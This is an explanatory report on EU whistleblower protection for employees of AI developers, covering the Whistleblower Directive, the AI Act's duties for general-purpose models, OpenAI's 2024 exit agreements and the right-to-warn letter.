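# Whistleblower protection for AI developers' employees under EU law

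## Background: AI developers, their employees and the EU rules

Whistleblower protection law shields people from punishment at work after they report wrongdoing or danger. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive (the Directive), sets common minimum rules for member states. It covers people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, the environment and personal data. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The change matters most to people who work for AI developers, the companies that build and train such models.

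### What insiders can see

Before a developer releases a model, its staff test what the model can do, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and protect the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Bad test results, incidents and security failures occur inside the company, often before the public has heard of the model.

Outsiders mostly know what AI developers choose to tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they make public. The average scores were 47% for the models' risks, 31% for the steps developers take against those risks, and 15% for the models' effects once in use. It was also unclear whether leading developers used basic security precautions such as access controls and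 insider threat detection. The scores measure only what developers publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes little has good or bad practices.

Regulators also have difficulty learning about models that a company runs only for its own use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that they cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them. The paper adds that to show that a law applies to a system, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power was used to train it, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. An employee who reports can give the regulator some of this information.

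Past cases suggest that whistleblowers nearly always work for the organisation at fault. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found this in at least 90% of its cases. The sample is small, but the figure is high enough to explain why the law concentrates on the workplace. There is also some evidence that whistleblowing helps enforcement. In an overview of the Directive for a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Koivula and Koch credit the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with helping to recover more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. The SEC regulates finance, where the rules are old and detailed, so the result may not carry over to AI.

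An employee can report only what someone in the company has noticed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of what they build, and they want outside experts to test models as well.

### Whistleblowers, retaliation and contracts

A whistleblower is a person who reports or discloses wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. Retaliation is any detriment, such as dismissal, demotion or legal action, that someone imposes because of the report. Under the Directive's definition, the report must have prompted the act, so a company that dismisses a whistleblower for an unrelated reason has not retaliated. The definition covers any such act that "causes or may cause unjustified detriment", so an act can be retaliation before it has caused harm.

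Two kinds of contract term can keep people quiet before anyone retaliates. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public information. For example, an engineer who leaves a developer and says at a conference that its published safety report is weak has broken a non-disparagement clause but not a non-disclosure agreement. Both can still apply after the job ends, which is why the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements concerned people who were leaving or had already left.

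A whistleblower has three routes. Take an engineer who discovers that a developer keeps its model weights on a badly protected server:

- Internal reporting means using a channel run by or for the employer. The engineer tells the compliance department, or an outside firm that runs the company's reporting line.
- External reporting means going to a public authority, such as a national regulator.
- Public disclosure means making the information available to everyone, for instance by giving it to a newspaper.

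Koivula and Koch explain that whistleblowers under the Directive may freely choose to report internally, externally, or both at once, but that they are protected when they disclose information publicly only under certain conditions.

### What a regulation, a directive and a code each bind

EU rules on this subject come in three legal forms, and the form decides whom an employee can hold to them.

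A regulation is the most direct type of EU law. According to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, it is binding in its entirety and applies in every member state as soon as it enters into force, without needing a national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so a company with duties under it owes them in both Ireland and Poland, whatever the two countries' parliaments have done.

A directive requires member states to achieve a result by a deadline but lets them choose the form and methods. States achieve the result by passing national law, a step known as transposition. For an employee in Germany, a court therefore enforces German law against the employer. The Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards, so a state may give whistleblowers more protection than the directive requires, but not less.

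When a state transposes a directive late or badly, a person can sometimes rely on the directive itself in a national court, according to *European Union directives*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal website. The directive's terms must be unconditional, sufficiently clear and precise, and give rights to individuals, and the person can rely on them only against the state. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Marshall*, a case about an English health authority, that one private party cannot use an untransposed directive against another. A researcher at a state laboratory might therefore invoke the Directive against the laboratory, while an engineer at a private AI developer could not invoke it against the company. The engineer could still, under certain conditions, seek compensation from the state for transposing the Directive late or badly. The Commission can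 also take the state to court, which may lead to a fine but does not restore the engineer's job.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, is voluntary. A provider that signs it (a signatory) may rely on it to show compliance with the AI Act. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate means of meeting them. Only a harmonised standard, not the Code, creates a legal presumption of compliance, according to an October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and at the time of that update the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

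For employees, the Code's weakness is that its provision on retaliation, Measure 8.3, applies only to signatories. Because the legal duties are in the AI Act, a signatory that departs from the Code has not broken the law for that reason alone, but it can no longer use the Code to prove that it complies.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. The European Commission applies them to providers inside and outside the EU, so a Californian company that sells access to its model in France is covered. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first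 two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is, roughly, large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can add other models. Providers of these models have four further duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

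The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

### Breach of law and danger without a breach

The Directive protects people who report breaches, which are acts or omissions that are unlawful under the EU rules the Directive covers or that defeat the object or purpose of those rules. A company can therefore commit a breach while complying with the wording of a rule, but not every danger is a breach.

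Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the gap with the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. The release breaks a promise and may be clearly risky, but it may not break any law. Most of the whistleblower laws in the survey they draw on focus on violations of law, so none of them might apply to an employee who reported such a release.

Koivula and Koch use a case much like the badly protected server, a model with systemic risk and inadequate cybersecurity, as their example of a report that the Directive now covers. It is covered because Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate security. An employee may be just as worried when the company has breached no legal duty, but in this example the company has failed to meet one.

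Article 55 narrows the gap considerably for the largest models. Its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is so broad that a provider which knows of a grave danger and does nothing has probably breached it. The skipped safety policy could also be a breach if the skipped steps included the evaluation the law requires. An employee therefore has to ask which step the company skipped and whether the article covers the model.

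Other cases are harder to classify. The duty to report serious incidents does not clearly cover near misses, because the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If staff stop a dangerous failure before it causes harm, the company may not have to report it to the AI Office, but the failure may still show that the company has neglected its duty to mitigate risks. The model's release date also matters, because a provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the amended text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Until then, a weakness that could be a breach in a newer model is arguably not yet one in an older model.

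The largest doubt is whether an employee would be protected when reporting risks that arise only from a developer's in-house use of a model. Koivula and Koch consider this unclear, and the wording of the AI Act supports arguments on both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55 refers to systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

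Employees who make an honest mistake about such questions of law can still be protected, because the Directive requires only that they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within its scope. An employee who knows that no rule forbids what the company is doing has a much weaker claim, however great the danger.

There are arguments for and against protecting reports of danger when no rule has been broken. Several current and former employees of AI companies argued in 2024 for a "right to warn", and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk, on the model of cybersecurity. Their reasoning has force because AI technology moves faster than legislation, so the newest dangers are the least likely to have a rule against them. However, a court can check an alleged breach against a rule, which is harder to do with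 a danger because it is a forecast on which competent colleagues may disagree. Broader protection would also lead to more disclosures of trade secrets and of details that could help an attacker, some of them over risks that prove unfounded.

### Key dates

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026.

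- **23 October 2019:** The EU adopts the Whistleblower Directive.
- **17 December 2021:** The deadline for member states to transpose it passes.
- **May 2024:** The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements breaks out.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, though most of its rules do not apply yet.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code.
- **November 2025:** The AI Office opens an online tool for whistleblowers. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that protection against retaliation will extend to reports of AI Act infringements only from August 2026.
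- **2 August 2026:** Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, takes effect. On the same day the AI Office gains its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models.

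## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to cancel shares that employees had already earned if they left without signing exit papers, which included a promise not to disparage the company. California law governed the papers, so the case does not test any EU rule. But the leaked documents show in unusual detail how a developer can keep former employees quiet without dismissing or suing anyone.

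### What departing staff had to sign

In mid-May 2024 two senior safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned from OpenAI in the same week. Leike's first public message was "I resigned", and other former employees were saying nothing. Piper (2024) gave a reason for this silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a story for the news site Vox. Departing employees received an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper read it as also forbidding them to admit that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

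Vox later published the papers. The set that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers began with a letter confirming the resignation, which told them to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. The release itself was a contract of 25 paragraphs, and its main terms were these:

- The leaver would not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" (paragraph 14). The paragraph has no end date, which is why Piper could describe the ban as lifelong.
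- The leaver would keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever" (paragraph 10). There were exceptions for a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but if one of them told somebody else, the leaver was liable.
- The leaver would keep OpenAI's proprietary information confidential (paragraph 12). Besides trade secrets, this included the company's policies, practices, staffing and "philosophies".
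- The leaver gave up existing legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed (paragraph 6).
- If the leaver broke the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages and legal fees and take back the equity (paragraph 11).

OpenAI offered nothing new in exchange. Under paragraph 1, what leavers received for signing was the right to keep equity they had already earned.

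The ban on disparagement was slightly narrower than a ban on all criticism, because it covered only statements made in a way likely to damage OpenAI's reputation. This limit probably gave former employees little comfort, since an engineer who wanted to say that OpenAI tested its models badly could not know in advance how an arbitrator would interpret it. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

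The papers still let leavers file charges with, or give information to, "any state or federal agency", but leavers gave up any money they might recover as a result. Another paragraph refers more generally to government agencies, so it is unclear whether a leaver could have taken a concern to a foreign authority such as the European Commission. (Employees cannot sign away their rights under the Directive.) Nothing in the papers allowed a leaver to take a concern to a journalist or an outside safety researcher.

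The secrecy clause also affected people who still worked at OpenAI, because those who left could not tell them about the terms they would face on leaving. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an internet forum, the company had bound hundreds of former employees in this way while many current ones did not know. An employee who knew about the clause could have asked about it before accepting a job or equity. Most learned of it only after resigning, when they had the most to lose.

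Departing employees also had little time to take advice. The resignation letter gave them 60 days to sign the release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven. A second Vox story by Piper, published on 22 May, quoted emails in which OpenAI's representatives pressed leavers to meet the shorter deadline. When one former employee asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

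### Vested equity and the power to block a sale

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company. Start-ups often pay their staff largely in equity, usually granted on a schedule to give them a reason to stay. Equity that an employee has already earned under the schedule is vested. Vox explained that employees tend to think of vested equity as pay they have received, which the company can no more take back than last year's salary.

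OpenAI's staff held units in a management company linked to a holding company called Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the standard vesting schedule. A quarter of the units vest on the first anniversary, and the rest vest in equal monthly parts over the next three years. For example, an engineer who receives 4,800 units and leaves after two and a half years has 3,000 vested units, with 1,200 from the first anniversary and 100 from each of the next 18 months. The remaining 1,800 lapse, as unvested equity normally does when people leave.

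Under section 7.5(c), OpenAI would cancel a departing employee's units, including vested ones, unless the employee signed a general release of claims within 60 days. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Section 7.5(c) required only a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over past events. But the release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, and OpenAI included the non-disparagement clause in that form. To keep the 3,000 units, an engineer who had no wish to sue therefore still had to promise not to criticize the company.

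The threat was stronger because OpenAI was a private company, so former staff could not sell their units on a stock market as Google shareholders can. They could not transfer units to anyone without consent, and they normally had to wait for a tender offer, an event at which the company lets holders sell to chosen buyers. Under section 7.9, the manager of Aestas, itself an OpenAI company, decided when a tender offer took place, at what price, how many units people could sell and who could take part. It could therefore leave a former employee with units worth millions on paper and no way to sell them.

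OpenAI threatened to exclude at least one former employee from future tender offers. He had refused to sign the first set of papers and found a lawyer. According to Vox, the company then stopped saying that it could cancel his units and sent new documents, which warned that he would be excluded unless he signed. Because this second threat did not depend on cancelling units, OpenAI could have carried it out and still said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

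The 2023 agreement also let OpenAI remove a member if it decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, and then cancel that person's units at its sole discretion. The clause has no exception for people who criticise the company. A court might not have allowed OpenAI to use it against a critic, but a former employee thinking of speaking out would have had to risk losing their units.

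### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The best-known person to refuse was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasting AI progress. The New York Times told his story in June 2024. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more effort guarding against AI's risks. By his account, Altman agreed, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team in an email that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

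Kokotajlo then declined to sign the exit papers. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME reported about $2 million. The difference is unsurprising because the units had no market price. Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He gave this estimate in an online discussion that the forum user simeon_c had started by suggesting that donors compensate him. He confirmed that the total included the equity, so he was prepared to give up more than five times what the family would have left.

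Kokotajlo said in the same discussion that he mainly wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Because he had not accepted a non-disparagement clause, he could say in public that he thought the company reckless. But the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still applied, so he could not safely support that criticism with an internal test result or an unpublished incident report.

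Few people could do the same. Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure. Kokotajlo wrote that his family was doing fine without the money, but a colleague with debts or a sick relative might have needed it.

### OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI changed course within a week. After Piper's first story appeared on 17 May, a spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied only that the "statement reflects reality."

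On 18 May Altman apologised on social media. He wrote that the exit documents should never have contained a provision about cancelling equity, that the company had never used it, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that OpenAI's team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Altman may well be right that OpenAI never took back any equity, but that is weak evidence of how much the threat mattered. If nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet, the company has no reason to carry it out.

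What the executives knew is disputed. Altman signed the 2023 Aestas agreement, which contains the cancellation clause, and Kwon signed the exit letter that warned departing employees about their units. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge and received no direct answer. Altman's signature comes at the end of more than fifty pages of legal drafting and does not prove that he had read section 7.5. In a court declaration in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). His accusation is not a court finding, and the declaration supported Elon Musk's side in a lawsuit against the company.

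On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message, in which OpenAI promised that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". Kokotajlo kept his units under those terms. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it.

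The release had limits:

- It did not cover people whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.
- It left the confidentiality agreements in place, so former staff could now give opinions but still not disclose internal facts.
- OpenAI made no firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Piper argued that it should commit to never excluding anyone for criticising it or refusing to sign.

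Outsiders could not easily check how many people OpenAI had released. Soon afterwards, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. Many may have received the email and felt no need to announce it.

Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it, because a former employee who still owns it loses money if the criticism lowers its value. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, describes a former OpenAI researcher, Andrew Ho, who said in July 2026 that he could not sell about $700,000 of vested shares until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. Ho publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and said that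 he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Coxon gave up pay he had not yet earned, as anyone who leaves early does, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take pay that people had already earned. A law against retaliation can address such a threat much more easily than it can address the ordinary wish to see one's shares go up.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

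OpenAI's reversal did not settle whether the old agreements were legal. One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about them to the SEC, the US financial regulator, and on 1 July 2024 their lawyer sent a further letter to its chair, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint widely known on 13 July. The complaint concerned OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements, not only the exit papers.

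Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reports two main allegations. Employees allegedly needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and allegedly had to give up any whistleblower award from the government. The SEC pays people whose information leads to large penalties, so someone who has signed away that payment has less reason to risk reporting.

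The legal basis was mainly an SEC rule, 21F-17(a). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that this rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities law violations to the agency. Whistleblower Network News adds that such SEC rules apply to privately held companies like OpenAI as well as publicly traded ones. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer called the agreements clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, and said they might also breach federal obstruction of justice laws. Kohn wanted the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct that they had deterred employees from reporting.

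The exit papers that Vox published only partly support these allegations. They expressly allowed departing employees to give information to federal agencies, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to ask for consent first. But they also kept in force the confidentiality agreement that employees had signed when they joined, and that agreement or another contract may have contained the consent requirement. The papers better support the allegation about awards, since departing employees waived "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf.

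According to Legal Dive, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, who later sponsored a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, asked Altman for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked for records of every request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, OpenAI's answer to each, and the number and outcome of any SEC investigations of the company (Grassley, 2024).

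The Washington Post could not determine in July 2024 whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and no outcome appears to have become public since. The lack of public information is weak evidence either way, because the SEC generally keeps investigations confidential and may close one without announcing it.

Even a complete victory would have helped only some whistleblowers, because the SEC's rule protects people who report possible violations of securities law. An employee who believed that a model was dangerous could use the rule if they also believed that OpenAI had misled its investors about the danger, but not if they believed the company had been open with investors about it.

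### The right-to-warn letter

A few weeks earlier, on 4 June, a group of current and former AI company employees had raised this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to let current and former staff speak about risks. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all four current employees. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that these employees feared retaliation. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

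The signatories pointed out that AI companies know far more than outsiders about the risks of their systems. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, which might be the ones failing to act on them.

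They argued that existing whistleblower law did not solve this because it deals mainly with unlawful conduct, and no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the group without charge, made the same point to the New York Times and called employees "an important line of safety defence". Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two years later illustrates the problem. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but feared that the pressure to compete would lead developers to skip steps in future. His warning came from inside experience but did not describe a breach of any law.

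In the EU, the argument has been somewhat weaker since the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act began to apply to the most capable models. It still holds for smaller models and for dangers that no legal duty covers.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. This demand is a direct answer to OpenAI's exit papers. It would rule out shutting critics out of a tender offer as well as cancelling their units. A company could still ban criticism on other subjects, such as its pay or its managers.
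2. A company would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check for themselves that the company cannot identify them, and would not have to trust its word.
3. A company would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same three bodies or with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
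4. A company would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public.

The fourth demand is the most controversial because it alone would let employees publish confidential information. Like the Directive, it would require further justification for public disclosure, but it would also cover risks that don't involve breaking the law.

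The letter asked companies for promises and did not call for legislation, although Kokotajlo and his group also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry. Promises are quicker to obtain than laws, but a company can usually change its own policy. OpenAI's staff had also just learned how much could depend on a clause they had not noticed.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held answered that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Held also said that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would continue to engage with governments and civil society. The statement did not commit OpenAI to any of the four demands, though the company had already met a large part of the first demand by dropping the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers.

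A hotline is useful when managers would fix a problem if they knew about it, but much less so when they already know and disagree. Kokotajlo had already taken his concern to the chief executive, by his own account without much effect, and an anonymous message to the same company would hardly have had more. This is why the second demand includes regulators and an independent organisation. However, a chief executive who hears an employee out and then decides otherwise has not necessarily done anything wrong, and an outside body would still have to judge who was right.

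Trade secrets are a harder problem because it can be difficult to explain why a model is dangerous without revealing how it works, and AI developers spend enormous sums on methods that a competitor could copy from a short description. The signatories accepted that employees should protect trade secrets when they criticise a company openly and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But the fourth demand has no explicit exception for trade secrets, and the letter does not specify who decides whether a disclosure was necessary or whether other processes have "failed". The company has little protection against a sincere mistake if the employee decides, and the employee has little protection at all if the company does. The natural solution is for a regulator or a court to decide afterwards, but that requires a law, not just a promise from the company.

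Some disclosures could also be dangerous in themselves. An engineer who tells a newspaper that a powerful model's weights sit on a badly protected server also tells potential thieves where to find them. Describing how to get round a model's safeguards could similarly help people misuse it. The second demand would deal with most such cases, since a regulator can act on a warning without publishing the details, provided it can keep them confidential. The interim rule in the fourth demand is the weak point, because it would let employees of a company with no adequate process go straight to the public, with no exception for information that would help an attacker. The signatories may have wanted to give companies a reason to set up a process quickly, but outsiders would bear part of the risk in the meantime.

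The demands also leave much to individual judgement. The letter never defines a "risk-related" concern, and the risks it mentions range from inequality and misinformation to human extinction. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Somebody who believes that will consider many disclosures justified that will seem reckless to a colleague who puts the chance at 1%.

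Other readers doubted that the signatories had much to disclose. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper safety review. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that the charges may have seemed so thin because the agreements employees had signed forbade them to say more. Kokotajlo's position fits that explanation, because he was free to criticise OpenAI but still owed it confidentiality. His position is equally consistent with having nothing worse to report, and nobody outside the company could tell which was true.

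## The EU Whistleblower Directive: channels, protection and record

The right-to-warn signatories asked AI companies to promise that staff could speak out. The EU had already put a narrower version into law in 2019, for people who report breaches of EU rules. The Directive sets out who is protected, which channels they may use to report and what retaliation it prohibits. Many of the national laws that transpose it fall short of its requirements.

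### Who receives protection

Article 4 protects people in the private and public sectors who learned of a breach through their work. Besides employees and civil servants, they include:

- self-employed people, and anyone working under a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers
- shareholders and board members
- volunteers and trainees, whether or not the company pays them
- people who have left the job, and applicants who learned of the breach while the company was recruiting them

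At an AI developer, the Directive covers a freelance tester who attacks a model before release, a worker at an outside firm that labels training data, and a former researcher who still holds shares. According to the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, nationality makes no difference, and protection requires a link with work because employers have power over people who depend on them for a living. A customer who notices the same fault as a worker is not protected, because the developer has no such power over the customer.

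The Directive also protects facilitators, such as a colleague who helps an engineer write a report. It extends protection to colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation in their own work, and to companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. If the engineer's sister is a consultant to the same developer, the developer may not cancel her contract because of the report.

Charities that advise whistleblowers are less well protected. Nowers and Terracol (2026) point out in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* that the Directive guarantees protection to facilitators only if they are individuals. France, Germany and Greece have extended this protection to civil society organisations, according to the *Raising the Floor EU Report* by Government Accountability Project, a US group that represents whistleblowers.

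### What counts as a breach

Article 2 lists the fields the Directive covers: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal health, public health, consumer protection, and personal data and network security. It also includes fraud against the EU budget, competition and state aid law, and some corporate tax avoidance. The Directive has also covered the AI Act since August 2026. Member states may protect reports on other subjects. France and the Netherlands have added matters of public interest, so an employee there may have some protection when reporting a danger that breaks no EU rule.

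The Directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, so that it covers abusive practices that look lawful. Suppose a developer divides one training run between two subsidiaries so that neither appears to cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. Even if the division satisfied the wording of the AI Act, an employee could argue that it defeated the Act's purpose.

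An employee does not need proof to report a breach, because Article 5 defines "information on breaches" to include reasonable suspicions, breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to, and attempts to conceal a breach. An engineer could therefore report a release plan that leaves no time for a compulsory safety evaluation. But the recitals exclude unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public, so a remark in the canteen that another team cuts corners would not be enough.

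Article 3 of the Directive leaves national security to the member states and does not affect the rules on classified information, legal and medical privilege, judges' deliberations or criminal procedure. The Directive therefore does not allow an engineer working on a classified military model to reveal classified details, or a lawyer to reveal what a client said in confidence. The recitals do, however, allow accountants and other professionals to report information covered by their professional rules if that is necessary to reveal a breach.

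### Reasonable grounds and motive

Besides reasonable grounds for believing the report, Article 6 requires whistleblowers to have used one of the permitted routes.

A court judges a person's belief by what they knew when they made the report. If an engineer reports an unprotected server without knowing that the security team fixed it that morning, she is still protected. People who knowingly report something false are not protected, and Article 23 requires states to penalise them.

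Under the recitals, a whistleblower's motive should be irrelevant. An engineer who reports a genuine breach partly because her manager passed her over for promotion has the same protection as one who acts from conscience. Many older laws required "good faith", and Government Accountability Project explains that this allowed employers to argue in court about the whistleblower's intentions instead of the alleged wrongdoing.

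Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. If an employer later identifies an anonymous whistleblower and retaliates, that person can qualify for the same protection as other whistleblowers.

### Reporting inside the company

Article 8 requires companies with 50 or more workers to have a channel for internal reports. Firms in some regulated fields, such as financial services, need one at any size, and member states may extend the duty to smaller firms with risky activities. A company must open the channel to its own workers but not necessarily to contractors or former staff, who may have to report to an authority instead.

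Article 9 sets deadlines for responding to reports. If an engineer reports on 1 March that her company keeps its model weights on a badly protected server, the company must acknowledge the report by 8 March. An impartial person or department must then look into it diligently and tell her by 8 June what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The company need not have fixed the problem by then, so it would meet the deadline by replying on 8 June that it will move the weights in September.

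Only authorised staff may learn that the engineer made the report, unless she consents or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or a court case. Her employer may still be able to identify her if only three people had access to the server logs.

The Government Accountability Project also warns that when a company runs a reporting channel in bad faith, managers can learn what evidence exists and gain time to hide it or discredit the employee. The group found that only nine member states clearly require the people who run reporting channels to be independent.

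### Reporting to an authority

The engineer may also go straight to a public authority. Member states must encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach and they see no risk of retaliation, but Article 10 does not allow states to require it. According to the recitals, an authority would be the better choice when, for example, the person in charge is involved in the breach, somebody might destroy evidence, or the problem is urgent.

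An authority must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. It must also tell the whistleblower the final outcome of any investigation, following national procedures. If the report reaches the wrong authority, that authority must pass it on securely and tell the whistleblower. An authority may use trade secrets in the report only as far as proper follow-up requires. Article 6(4) gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities.

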